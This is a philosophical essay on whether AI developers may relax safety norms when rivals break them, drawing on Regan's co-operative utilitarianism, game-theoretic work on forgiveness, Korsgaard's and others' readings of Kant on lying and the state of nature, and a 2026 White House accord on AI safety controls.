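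Regan wants a theory that he calls adaptable. However many people satisfy it, they must be certain to produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. He proves that no theory can guarantee this if it only tells people which acts to perform, such as pushing a button. His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore also covers their attitudes and beliefs. It asks each person to do five things:

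1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort to produce the best consequences.
2. Find out who else is willing, understands the situation and can identify the other cooperators.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving or is disposed to behave.
4. Work out the best plan for the group of cooperators, given that behaviour.
5. Do your own part in the plan.

If Poof is selfish and won't push his button, Whiff shouldn't push his either and should accept an outcome worth 6. If both are cooperators and recognise each other as such, both push. A person who finds no other cooperators does what act utilitarianism requires. Regan quotes Colin Strang's example of a lifeboat that needs a crew of two, where a lone volunteer can only stand ready and wait.

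In the example of the five developers, the careful developer must first be willing to work with anyone who will keep the safety norm. It then excludes the two companies that have broken the norm, but it can't assume that the other two are cooperators. On Regan's account, Poof isn't cooperating if he pushes only because he wrongly thinks it will benefit him. Similarly, a company that has stayed below the agreed level only because it is short of computing power may go past it as soon as it can.

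If both turn out to be genuine cooperators, the third step is to find out whether the two reckless companies would carry on regardless or might stop if somebody exposed them. The best plan for the other three depends on the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each company that trains past the level has an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all five do so, the total risk is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent. If only the two reckless companies do, it is about 6 per cent. If the other three hold back and also publish joint evidence that has a one-in-three chance of stopping both rivals in time, the risk falls to about 4 per cent. On these figures, the best plan is to hold back and publish the evidence. If the rivals were certain to cause the catastrophe and nobody could stop them, restraint would achieve nothing, so Regan's theory wouldn't require it.

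Regan's procedure goes wrong if cooperators misidentify one another. Two careful companies that each mistake the other for a rule-breaker could both abandon the norm, just as Whiff and Poof can both fail to push. But a little doubt about a partner does not justify refusing to cooperate. If Whiff gives Poof a probability *p* of pushing, then pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*). Pushing is better whenever *p* is above 3/8, so Whiff should push even if he thinks Poof is somewhat more likely not to push than to push.

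Regan was offering an alternative to rule consequentialism, and his theory has no independent rules against theft or deceit. If the best plan for the three careful companies were to sabotage their rivals' computers, they would have to do it. A rule consequentialist could borrow his procedure without this implication. The ideal code could include a rule to find the others who will keep a norm and make the best plan with them that breaks no other important rule. People could learn this rule fairly easily. They could not learn Regan's full procedure, but he says he cares more about theory than practice.

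### Feuds and forgiveness in repeated games

Developers following a joint plan will have to deal with the same rivals many times, often with unreliable evidence. Game theorists have studied a simple version of this problem, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, but players who meet again can reward and punish each other.

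Discover's *Forgiveness Math* describes the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1978 and 1979. The simplest program, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport, who submitted it, saw the arms race between the superpowers as a prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat as a logical strategy for it.

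But tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two players using it defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in turn, and the feud continues until another accident ends it or makes it worse. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically however rare the mistakes are.

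*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a formula for the loss. Let ρ be the rate at which players wrongly defect after cooperation, divided by the rate at which they wrongly cooperate after defection. With the scores above, two players who otherwise follow tit for tat average (ρ² + 5ρ + 3) ÷ (1 + ρ)² per round. If the two rates are equal, ρ is 1 and the average is 2.25, which is 25 per cent less than they would get from unbroken cooperation and the same as they would get by tossing coins. If the first rate is nine times the second, the average is only 1.29. Reducing both rates by the same proportion doesn't help, because feuds then start less often but last longer.

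The remedy is to forgive some defections deliberately. Suppose a player always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives each defection with probability *q*. She wants *q* to be as high as possible, so that feuds end quickly, without making it profitable to exploit her. Two limits apply:

- Someone who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 5 − 3 = 2. With probability 1 − *q* she retaliates, and he gets 0 instead of 3 in that round. Defecting doesn't pay if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can't be more than 1/3.
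- Someone who always defects gets 5 when she forgives him and 1 when she doesn't, an average of 1 + 4*q*. This is no better than the 3 he would get by cooperating if *q* is at most 1/2.

The stricter limit is 1/3, so she should forgive one defection in three. After an accidental defection, two such players retaliate twice between them, on average, before cooperation resumes. If each defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time after the other cooperates, they average a payoff of 2.97 each per round, almost the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

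Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak found that this strategy, called generous tit for tat, could also win an evolutionary contest. They divided a simulated population equally among 100 strategies, 99 chosen at random and one very close to tit for tat, and let the more successful ones multiply. Players who nearly always defected took over at first. When the defectors had few victims left, the strict retaliators playing close to tit for tat spread, and then more generous players replaced them. Without strict retaliators at the start, the defectors won. Sigmund compared the retaliators to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves later proved that a generous strategy can drive out the others in a version with three strategies, provided it isn't too forgiving.

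Experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the experimenters sometimes changed the players' intended moves. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, the successful strategies involved not retaliating at the first defection, and many also involved trying to restore cooperation after punishing someone. A later replication succeeded, according to FORRT's entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in an atlas of replication studies.

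Leniency is riskier when it is predictable. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but it came twenty-fourth of 63 in the second, according to Discover, because some opponents exploited it by defecting every other round. A rule that let every AI company break the safety norm once without consequences would invite similar exploitation.

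### When there may be no next round

Sigmund warned that very few real interactions reduce to a prisoner's dilemma. The most obvious difference in a race to build advanced AI is that it may end in a way nobody can undo, such as a catastrophe or a permanent lead for one company. Retaliation deters people only if they expect to be around to suffer it. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another, and that one player threatens never to cooperate again after a single defection. Cooperating throughout is then worth 3 ÷ (1 − *w*) to the other player, while defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*). The threat works only if *w* is at least 1/2. Retaliation is therefore unlikely to deter a company that thinks its next model will probably end the race.

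Forgiveness is also more dangerous among AI developers than in the game. A player who ignores a defection loses a few points and can win them back later. If an untested system might cause a catastrophe, ignoring a breach could do far more harm than any amount of future cooperation could make up for. The experiments therefore support letting a rival back in once it has returned to the norm, but not waiting for a second breach before responding.

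Retaliation in the game hurts only the opponent, but a developer that answers a breach by also training past the level endangers the public and the two companies that have kept the norm, and it may not hurt the reckless companies any more than anyone else. A player can only cooperate or defect, while a developer can also ask questions, produce evidence or call in an inspector.

### Five responses to a breach

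Any rule about responding to breaches will sometimes lead people to punish the innocent. Suppose each company has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the norm each year, and its rivals detect 90 per cent of real breaches but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of innocent companies. Over 1,000 company-years, there would be 90 correct suspicions and 45 mistaken ones, so a third would be false. If rivals acted only when a second, independent check with the same error rates confirmed the suspicion, about 3 per cent of their responses would be against innocent companies, but they would miss 19 per cent of real breaches instead of 10.

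This is a strong argument for beginning with a private warning. An innocent company can clear itself, and one that has made an honest mistake can correct it. Most people already learn to take a complaint to the person concerned first, so the rule would be easy to teach. But a warning does nothing to stop deliberate rule-breakers and gives them time to hide the evidence. The code should therefore allow only a short delay before the next step, and no delay when the danger is immediate.

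Reporting the suspected breach to an authority that can inspect both companies takes the judgement away from a competitor who stands to gain from a guilty verdict. It also makes a feud less likely, since neither company has to decide when the other has been punished enough. If society taught the duty to report widely, many of the reports would come from inside the reckless companies. Suppose 50 engineers know about a breach, 45 of them accept the duty, and each of those 45 has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90 per cent. The chance would be lower if reckless companies hired people who rejected the duty, but a company that expected to be found out would still have a reason not to commit the breach.

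Publishing the evidence can put pressure on a rival where no authority has the power or will to act. However, a false accusation does more damage in public, and companies would be tempted to smear their competitors. Publication could also lead companies that copy their rivals' conduct to break the rules too. The code would therefore probably require evidence that outsiders can check, and favor confidential reports where an effective regulator exists. Where there is no such regulator, publication may be the best option left.

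Withdrawing cooperation is the closest of these responses to tit for tat, and the lessons about forgiveness apply to it most directly. A developer might end a commercial partnership or refuse to share computing power, and offer to resume once inspectors confirm that the rival is following the norm again. It should keep sharing safety research and warnings about dangerous faults, because withholding them would make a reckless company more dangerous.

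Penalties of this kind may still not be enough. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2023) presents a model in which harsher punishment of defectors brings sharply diminishing returns and never eliminates defection. Strong enough taxes, subsidies or effects on reputation can make cooperation self-enforcing by changing everyone's incentives. If the same is true of AI companies, the code should shift some effort from punishing rivals to getting common rules adopted.

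The remaining option is retaliation in kind, which means lowering one's own safeguards because a rival has lowered its own. Even if nobody broke the norm, a 5 per cent yearly rate of false suspicion per company would give the five companies about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each year, and a better than even chance within three years. If they all had a policy of matching rivals and acted on each suspicion, one false alarm could lead all five to train past the level, which on the earlier figures would raise the risk of catastrophe from zero to about 14 per cent.

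Defenders of matching can point to Sigmund's police force and argue that cooperation needs people who are willing to retaliate. The threat may deter some first breaches. But if inspections, fines or lost contracts can deter them as well, the ideal code does not need a penalty that falls on the public. The argument for matching is stronger where no regulator exists and the reckless company needs nothing from anyone else. Even there, the code has to be judged by what happens when deterrence fails, because people who have internalised a rule of matching will carry out the threat. In the example, that would raise the risk from about 6 per cent to 14 per cent.

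The best code would therefore probably never include lowering one's safeguards as a punishment. It might let a developer drop a precaution that no longer protects anyone. If all five companies had agreed to keep a dangerous training method secret and one of them published it in full, the others would gain little by continuing to guard it, and Smith's first rule would release them from the agreement. Testing safeguards before training is different, because it protects people from the developer's own system whatever its rivals do.

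## Kantian duties toward people who do wrong

Rule consequentialists decide whether a developer should go on testing its safeguards by comparing the results of different rules. Kant starts with the duty and only then asks what other people's conduct changes. He admits in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that someone who follows the moral law can't count on other people to do the same, or on nature to make her happy. But he holds that the law "still remains in full force, because it commands categorically", so its authority doesn't depend on what she wants or stands to gain.

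So a rival's breach cannot release the developer from morality. But Kant does not settle in this passage what morality requires after a breach, because a maxim can include an exception for other people's wrongdoing. "Tell the truth, except to murderers" and "Keep the safety norm, except when rivals break it" are both candidates for universal laws.

### The murderer at the door

Kant's most notorious discussion of how to treat a wrongdoer is his short 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. A friend has taken refuge in your house, and a man who means to kill him comes to the door and asks whether he is inside. You cannot avoid answering yes or no. The French writer Benjamin Constant had argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant replied that you must still tell the truth. He added that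 if you lie, but your friend has slipped out unnoticed and the murderer meets him in the street, a court may hold you responsible for your friend's death.

One could defend matching rivals' safety violations the way Constant defended lying, by arguing that a company that breaks the safety norm has no right to other companies' restraint. That may be true, but on Constant's principle the developer would also have to ask whether anyone else has a right to its restraint.

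Kant regarded his formulas as versions of one law, but Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that they give different answers about lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is. On her reading of the universal-law test, most lies fail because they would not achieve their purpose if everyone told them for that purpose. But this murderer must assume that you don't know his intention, so he would expect the truth from you even if everyone always lied to murderers. The lie would still work, and the test therefore doesn't rule it out. By deceiving you, he has put himself in a "morally unprotected position". If he announced his intention, this argument would not apply, and Korsgaard thinks you could then only refuse to answer, unless he forced an answer out of you.

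The formula of humanity is stricter. On Korsgaard's reading, you treat someone merely as a means if you act towards her in a way she cannot assent to. To assent, she must know what is going on and have some power over it, so deception and coercion both make assent impossible. If a friend sees through your false promise to repay a loan and gives you the money anyway, she is knowingly making you a gift rather than accepting the promise. A lie deceives only someone who does not know it is a lie, so every lie fails this test, including a lie to a murderer.

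### An ideal to live by and principles for dealing with evil

Korsgaard resolves the conflict with a two-level theory modelled on Rawls's. Rawls first worked out what justice would require if everyone complied and conditions were favourable, and then asked what to do when those assumptions fail. Korsgaard argues that in ordinary life we should live by the formula of humanity. Where doing so would make us tools of evil, the formula becomes a goal to work towards, much as peace does in Kant's rules for conduct in war. The universal-law formula applies everywhere, so however bad our circumstances, we cannot justify doing something that others in the same circumstances could not also do.

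The ideal also helps to rank departures from it. Korsgaard notes that Kant considered lying worse in itself than coercion, because lying attacks a person's reason directly. This suggests that someone strong enough to stop the murderer by force should do that rather than lie. Cardinal Newman gave similar advice: "to knock the man down, and to call out for the police".

Even when a lie is permissible, you still need a reason to tell it. Korsgaard finds two reasons to lie to the murderer. You have a duty to help your friend, and a duty of self-respect not to let a murderer use your honesty for his own ends. She contrasts him with a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. If you see through him, the universal-law test permits you to lie and collect the money. But neither reason for lying applies, and it would be better to tell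 him you know what he is doing.

Korsgaard thinks her theory improves on the common-sense view that we may break a rule when keeping it would have very bad results. That view requires us to decide how bad the results must be, and it is hard to say why slightly bad results would not also justify breaking the rule. Rule consequentialists had the same trouble defining a disaster. Korsgaard instead asks whether evil has made the ideal impossible to live by, and what would bring us closer to conditions in which we could live by it. This still takes judgement, and she offers only two priorities to guide it. Justice comes before the pursuit of good ends such as other people's happiness, and respect comes before benevolence. If keeping the safety norm is a matter of justice, a company that broke it to bring the benefits of AI to more people would violate the first priority.

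Kugelberg and Stemplowska doubt that we need to imagine full compliance to find values that can guide us under partial compliance. We can think about what respect for persons involves without picturing a world where everyone shows it. If they are right, Korsgaard's practical advice still holds, and it depends less on the sort of imagined world Podgorski objects to.

Tamar Schapiro gives a different account of how other people's wrongdoing can change what we should do. In *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006), she argues that actions can be right or wrong in themselves and still become corrupted in nonideal circumstances. She had earlier distinguished between transgressing a shared practice and subverting it. A footballer who commits a foul transgresses, but the match goes on and the other players should keep to the rules. A team that bribes the referee subverts the practice.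 There may no longer be a real match, and players who keep to the rules may only be helping the cheats. Schapiro thinks the murderer has likewise refused to take part in honest conversation, so telling him the truth is no longer honesty in the normal sense. One objection is that he exploits the rules of conversation without abandoning them, and that one exploiter does not destroy the practice.

In the example of the five developers, the two reckless companies seem to be transgressing. The other three still protect people from their own systems by testing their safeguards, so the norm still serves its purpose. It would be subversion if all five companies belonged to a scheme for certifying safeguards and the reckless two had bribed the certifying body to approve anything. The developer might then lend credibility to worthless certificates by staying in the scheme, so it would have good reason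 to leave. It could still test its own safeguards after leaving.

### Stricter readings of Kant

Varden (2010) argues in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door* that Kant's essay concerns right, the part of morality that others may enforce, and that Kant is asking how a court should judge someone who answers a murderer. On her reading, you don't wrong the murderer by lying. He has no right to your information, and he wrongs you by forcing you to answer. But you do wrong "in general", because people could not make contracts or rely on what others told them if everyone were entitled to lie.

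This reading also explains why Kant holds the liar responsible for an accident. If you mislead the murderer, you share responsibility for whatever he does as a result, whereas if you tell the truth, the murder is his alone. Varden compares the liar to someone who gives a stranger false directions and is partly responsible if the stranger follows them into a dangerous neighbourhood and is robbed. She doesn't extend Kant's verdict to lying to a Nazi officer looking for hidden Jews. The officer claims to represent the state, but on Kant's account a regime that sets out to destroy people's rights is not a public authority, so nobody has a duty to tell him the truth.

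Applied to AI developers, Varden's reasoning implies that a company that keeps the safety norm is not responsible for its rivals' accidents, while one that breaks the norm is responsible for its own training run, however good its intentions. This favours restraint, but it may excuse the restrained developer too easily. Korsgaard finds it grotesque for someone who has told the murderer the truth to say that she did her part and the result is not her responsibility. A developer that kept the norm but stayed silent about two rivals that were endangering the public could be criticised in the same way.

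In *Getting at the Root of Evil*, Nisenbaum (2025) objects that Kant's conclusion leaves us powerless against evil on either reading. Korsgaard avoids this only by substantially revising Kant. On the legal reading, Kant overlooks that the murderer is attacking the system of rights that honesty is supposed to protect.

Nisenbaum gives a qualified defence of another strict view, that of Kant's younger contemporary J. G. Fichte. Fichte also forbade the lie, but he didn't expect you to give up your friend. He thought you should tell the murderer that you owe him no answer, that he seems to have evil intentions and should abandon them freely, and that you will defend your friend if he doesn't. Fichte suspected that philosophers overlook this option because they fear for their own lives. He believed that people do evil because they haven't reflected enough on their duty, so we should call on them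 to reflect on it.

Fichte's combination of strict honesty and open resistance is close to holding back and responding. Confrontation may work better on companies than on murderers, since executives have to justify themselves to employees, investors and courts. But it works only if the wrongdoer listens or the defender can stop him, and the developer in the example cannot stop its rivals.

Kant's strictness about lying may not apply to the safety norm. He allowed exceptions to some other duties, such as the duty not to use violence, and he treated honesty as special partly because he thought a liar violates a duty to herself. So even if we accept everything he wrote about the murderer, we still have to examine the developer's own maxim.

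### Testing the maxim of matching rivals

Suppose the developer's maxim is "When rivals weaken their safeguards, I will weaken mine to avoid falling behind". None of these philosophers tested this maxim, so the verdicts here are inferences from Kant's test and the premises of the example.

Kant describes two ways a maxim can fail. Some maxims, such as that of the lying promise, cannot be conceived as universal laws without contradiction. Others can be conceived as universal laws but not willed, such as a prosperous man's resolution never to help anyone. The human race could survive if everybody lived like that, but the man can't will it because he will sometimes need help himself.

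Two of the five companies have trained past the agreed level without testing their safeguards. If every company acted on the developer's maxim, the other three would do the same, and none would fall behind. The maxim involves no contradiction in conception, because every company could keep pace by matching its rivals.

Willing such a world is much harder. A universal law would cover more than AI, so airlines would stop inspecting engines, and drug companies would stop testing medicines, as soon as one competitor did. The developer's executives also fly and take medicines, so, like the man who refuses to help, they would be willing a world without something they need to pursue any ends at all. Kant anticipated their likely excuse. When we violate a duty, he wrote, we want everyone else to go on obeying the law while we allow ourselves a few exceptions that seem "insignificant and forced upon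 us".

Under Korsgaard's version of the test, the question is what others in the same circumstances could do. The developer's circumstances already include two breaches, so it doesn't help that there might never be a first breach if everyone had this maxim.

The result changes if the developer wants a lead over the two careful companies, which it would also gain by matching the two reckless ones. Its maxim then fails in the first way, since companies can't all get ahead of one another by dropping the same precaution. Its plan depends on other companies' restraint, just as a lying promise depends on other people's honesty.

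A more public-spirited maxim would be "When rivals weaken their safeguards, I will train past the level too, so that a careful company at the frontier can make the race less dangerous". On the earlier figures, the two reckless companies each create a 3 per cent risk, for a total of about 6 per cent. Suppose a careful company that joined them would add a 2 per cent risk, but its safety research would reduce each reckless company's risk to 1 per cent. If one careful company joined, the total risk would fall to about 4 per cent (1 − 0.99² × 0.98). If all three careful companies joined, and the second and third brought no further benefit, it would rise to about 7.8 per cent (1 − 0.99² × 0.98³).

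On these figures, the maxim achieves its purpose only if some of the companies that could act on it don't, so it too fails in the first way. The three careful companies could avoid this problem by agreeing that only one of them will join. Adding details to the maxim helps only if the developer really acts on them. If the developer would have matched one or three reckless rivals as readily as two, the number two is not part of its maxim.

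Even when the test gives the right verdict, it may do so for the wrong reason. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* discusses this problem in the case of killing. On the reading Korsgaard favours, a maxim of murder fails because murderers could not securely get what they wanted if everyone else murdered too. But the unfairness of killing while others refrain is hardly what makes killing wrong.

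Barbara Herman has tried to derive the duty not to injure people from what they need in order to act at all. Nobody can act without a working body, so we cannot will that everyone use violence whenever it suits them. However, this makes much of the duty an imperfect one in Kant's sense, like the duty to help others, and imperfect duties usually leave some latitude about when and how to fulfil them. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* instead treats all violence as a failure to respect the body and mind on which a person's capacity to reason depends, and therefore as a breach of a perfect duty, which leaves no such latitude.

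Herman's classification would matter to a developer because the developer might claim some latitude about when to protect people from its systems. If an untested training run is wrong, the main reason is surely that it could kill people outside the industry, not that it is unfair to the companies that hold back.

### What the developer owes its rivals and what it owes the public

A reckless company may lose some of its claims on the developer, much as Korsgaard's murderer loses his protection against deception. Suppose all five companies had promised to keep one another's safety problems confidential and to lend one another computing power in an emergency. The developer might no longer owe these things to the two companies that broke the norm, though it would still owe them to the two that kept it.

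The safety norm protects people outside the industry. They have deceived nobody and broken no agreement, so they have not put themselves in an unprotected position, and a rival's breach can't cancel what the developer owes them. In a variant of Kant's case, you could get rid of the murderer by telling him that your friend has gone next door, but he might hurt the neighbours while searching there. Korsgaard's argument permits you to deceive the murderer but not to endanger the neighbours, who have done nothing to you.

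The formula of humanity supports the same conclusion. Most people don't know when a company begins an untested training run and couldn't stop it if they did, so they can't assent to it. The company isn't using them as a means, since its plans would go just as well if they didn't exist. But Kant also requires us to treat people as ends, and a company that risks their lives to keep its place in a race does not do so.

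Drivers and builders also put strangers at risk without asking them, so a Kantian needs some way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. In the example, the developer has already endorsed the safety norm as a standard for every company, so it can hardly call the norm too demanding.

The best reply in defense of matching rivals is that falling behind also endangers the public. If careful companies drop out of the race, the most capable systems will belong to companies that don't test their safeguards. A developer's duty to the public may then seem to require keeping up.

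This reply changes the developer's maxim to one of protecting the public. A company that really had this aim would stop its training runs as soon as they no longer lowered the total risk, even if its rivals continued. It would also be willing to fall behind if another careful company were better placed to keep up, and might give that company its staff and computing power.

But suppose the developer passes these tests. Korsgaard, following Kant, ranks the duty to help people below the duty not to wrong them, so the developer may not wrong the public to save it from somebody else. That seems right when some people bear the danger and others benefit, as when you send the murderer next door. It is less convincing when the same people bear the danger and benefit. If the developer could lower the total risk from about 6 to 4 per cent by joining the race, everyone would be safer, so it would be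 strange to refuse for their sake.

A Kantian can answer that the developer should then ask the people it would put at risk. A surgeon may expose a patient to one danger to save him from a greater one, but she needs his consent unless he is unconscious and the operation can't wait. Korsgaard holds that if your plan depends on other people, you must tell them the facts and let them decide. A developer can't ask billions of people one by one, but it can publish its estimates and seek permission from a legislature or regulator. If no public body can answer in time, the developer's position is closer to that of the surgeon with an unconscious patient, and the Kantian case against joining is at its weakest, though the developer would still have a large financial interest in going ahead.

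## Kant on acting without assurance and the duty to create common laws

When no public body can decide in time whether a developer may put people at risk, the developer can rely only on its own judgement. Kant thought that people in this position have a duty to get out of it. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes a state of nature, which has no public laws, courts or enforcement. He argues that people who can't avoid dealing with one another must leave this state for a lawful condition. Until they do, some of their duties to one another depend on how the others behave.

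### What well-meaning people would still lack

Thomas Hobbes thought life without a sovereign would be violent because people compete with and fear one another, but Kant's argument applies "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein, 2009) explains what even such people would lack without a sovereign.

Someone who takes a piece of unowned land claims to put everyone else under a new duty to keep off it, even when she isn't there. The others never agreed to this, and a private person has no authority to impose duties on everyone else, so Kant thinks only a legislature acting for all of them can authorise such claims.

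Good people would also need a judge. Two neighbours can accept the same rules about property and honestly disagree about where their boundary runs, and neither has to give way to the other's opinion. Varden stresses in *Kant on Political Obligations* that virtue can't solve this problem, because the disagreement is reasonable.

Finally, they would lack assurance. Kant argues in §8 that I don't have to leave your belongings alone unless you assure me that you will leave mine alone. If I held back without that assurance, I would let you use my things for your purposes while I kept away from yours, and so let you treat me as a mere means. I don't have to keep holding back until you have robbed me. A public authority provides assurance by enforcing everyone's claims. If you take my pen, a court can make you return it or pay for it, so my right survives whatever you do, and you have little to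 gain by taking the pen.

Ripstein infers that the *Doctrine of Right* doesn't require people to act as they would in ideal circumstances, whatever their actual circumstances. It requires restraint from them only as part of a system of limits that others observe too. This part of Kant's theory therefore seems to avoid the ideal world objection, though only because it concerns duties that others may enforce. A person may still have ethical reasons to leave her neighbour's property alone.

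### Wronging nobody and still doing wrong

Kant makes two claims in §42 that are hard to reconcile:

- Nobody has to refrain from encroaching on what another person possesses if that person gives no equal assurance of restraint.
- People who choose to remain in a condition where nobody has this assurance "do wrong in the highest degree".

He even holds that people who feud in this condition do one another no wrong. It seems odd that they could all be acting so badly without wronging anyone.

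Ripstein reconciles the claims with Kant's distinction between material and formal wrong. A material wrong violates a particular person's right. Without public enforcement, people have no right to exclude others from things they aren't physically holding, so taking those things violates nobody's right. But people who choose to remain in this condition commit a formal wrong, because they prevent anyone from having secure rights to such things. In a footnote, Kant gives the example of an army that accepts a garrison's surrender and then breaks the terms. The army can't complain if its enemy later does the same, but both sides do wrong in the highest degree because they hand everything over to violence.

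People in a state of nature have some claims, which Kant calls provisional because they anticipate a lawful condition that could make them conclusive. On Ripstein's account, a provisional right would let a farmer resist someone who tried to drag her off her field, since that would be an attack on her person. But if she returned from a journey and found a stranger living there, throwing him out would be aggression, and he could rightfully resist. She could only insist that he join her under a common authority.

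One could object that a claim nobody has to respect isn't a right at all. The best answer is probably that the claim gives the farmer a case to bring before a court once one exists. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, emphasise that Kant treats the need for a lawful condition as a postulate of practical reason. This fits Ripstein's view that the need doesn't depend on how dangerous life would be without a lawful condition.

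### A league of states or a state of states

Kant applies the same pair of claims to states. In §54 he writes that states without common laws do not wrong one another by fighting, so long as neither side wants anything better, but that their condition is wrong in the highest degree and neighbouring states must leave it. He recommends a league with no sovereign power over its members. Any member may renounce it at any time, so the members must renew it from time to time.

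In the second "definitive article" of *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant bases the law of nations on a federation of free states. He gives two reasons for stopping short of a world state. Many peoples under one state would be one people, which would leave no relations between nations to regulate. And states already have lawful constitutions of their own, so others may not force them under a wider one, though they could force an individual. Yet later in the article, he concedes that, according to reason, states can leave lawlessness only by submitting to public coercive laws and forming a growing state of states. Because states don't want this, he settles for the federation as a "negative surrogate".

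In §61 Kant also objects on practical grounds that a state covering the whole world would be too large to govern or to protect its members. Rights between countries therefore remain provisional, and perpetual peace is unachievable, though states can keep getting closer to it. Varden concludes that on Kant's view, people can establish conclusive rights only within a state, but still have a duty to work towards the international ideal.

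Philosophers disagree about whether the league is enough. Jürgen Habermas objected that a league whose members may leave at will cannot secure a lasting peace, and that Kant's own reasoning calls for common laws that bind states. Pauline Kleingeld reads the league as a first step towards a state of states that countries would join voluntarily. She thinks Kant opposes forcing countries to join because this could destroy just institutions that some already have. Ripstein thinks Kant's argument about nations implies only that they must bring their disputes before a court.

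Habermas's worry seems especially serious for AI. A country that left an agreement to limit training could immediately start training in its existing data centres, and might gain a lead before the others could respond. A league for AI would need at least a long notice period for leaving, with inspections until that period ended.

### What a developer without assurance still owes

Courts can enforce AI companies' contracts and hold them liable for injuries they cause, and some American states already regulate advanced AI, so companies in the same country are not in a state of nature. Kant's argument therefore applies to them only by analogy, where those laws have gaps. It applies more directly to relations between countries. Neither Ripstein nor Varden discusses AI developers, so the applications here are inferences.

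Suppose that no law covers the safety norm and the five developers have only an informal understanding that they will keep it. If the developer trains past the agreed level after its two reckless rivals have done so, it does not wrong those rivals. Korsgaard's account of the murderer at the door supports a similar conclusion, but only because the murderer has done something wrong. Kant's argument about assurance would apply even before the first breach, if the rivals had given the developer no assurance that they would hold back. The two careful companies may have a stronger claim against the developer, since their record gives some assurance, though nothing stops them from breaking the norm later.

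People outside the industry are in a different position. Ripstein points out that the assurance argument covers only acquired rights, such as property and contract rights. Each person's right to her own body is innate, and others must respect it even without assurance from her. When I refrain from injuring you, I don't put my belongings at your disposal, and I may still defend myself if you attack me. Most members of the public couldn't train a dangerous AI system, so they have no matching restraint to promise. A lack of assurance, like a rival's breach, may therefore release the developer from its rivals' claims on it, but not from its duty to the public.

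The developer might claim to be acting in self-defence. Ripstein explains that without a court, two people can each honestly believe that the other is the aggressor, and neither has to accept the other's view. Two governments could easily see each other's AI programmes in this way. But a right of self-defence holds only against an aggressor, so it doesn't permit either government to endanger people in a third country.

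It is less clear how much risk a developer may impose before it wrongs anyone. Ripstein asks whether I wrong you if I startle you with a shout at the edge of a cliff, even though I never touch you. The physical facts don't settle this, or which small risks a company may impose on strangers. A 3 per cent chance of catastrophe is surely too high, but reasonable people could disagree about one in a million.

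The developer also cannot settle the matter by doing its best. If sincere effort were enough, Ripstein argues, other people's rights would depend on the developer's abilities and judgement. Those rights require an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and a public body to apply it. A company that publishes its own safety framework and then judges its own compliance provides neither.

For companies in one country, Kant's duty to leave the state of nature becomes a duty to help close the gap in the law. They can't close it by themselves, because a private association has only the powers its members give it, and members can withdraw. Even firm agreement on the shared limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed would not amount to a law. But companies can give legislators evidence and support binding rules. A company that lobbied against such rules, and then cited the lack of assurance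 as its reason for matching rivals, would be choosing to remain in the condition that Kant condemns. A company that held back without ever pressing for common rules would also neglect the duty. So §42 supports holding back and responding over holding back alone.

The law would also have to differ from property law. A court can order the return of a stolen pen, but it can't restore the victims of a catastrophe or make a ruined company compensate them. Developers would therefore need assurance from inspections before training, not just the prospect of damages afterwards.

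### Do the agreements of 2026 provide assurance?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies committed themselves to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess the controls, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and allowed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

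Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies set. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

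Trump described the accord as "almost like a constitution", as Political Wire reported in *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). But it doesn't put the signatories under a common authority, so it isn't a constitution in Kant's sense. The dates give the signatories a little assurance, since everyone will be able to see whether a company has announced its timetable, but it will be much harder to see whether its controls work. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, so competitors will learn little unless somebody publishes the results. And if two companies disagree about whether one of them has kept its word, they have no judge to settle the dispute.

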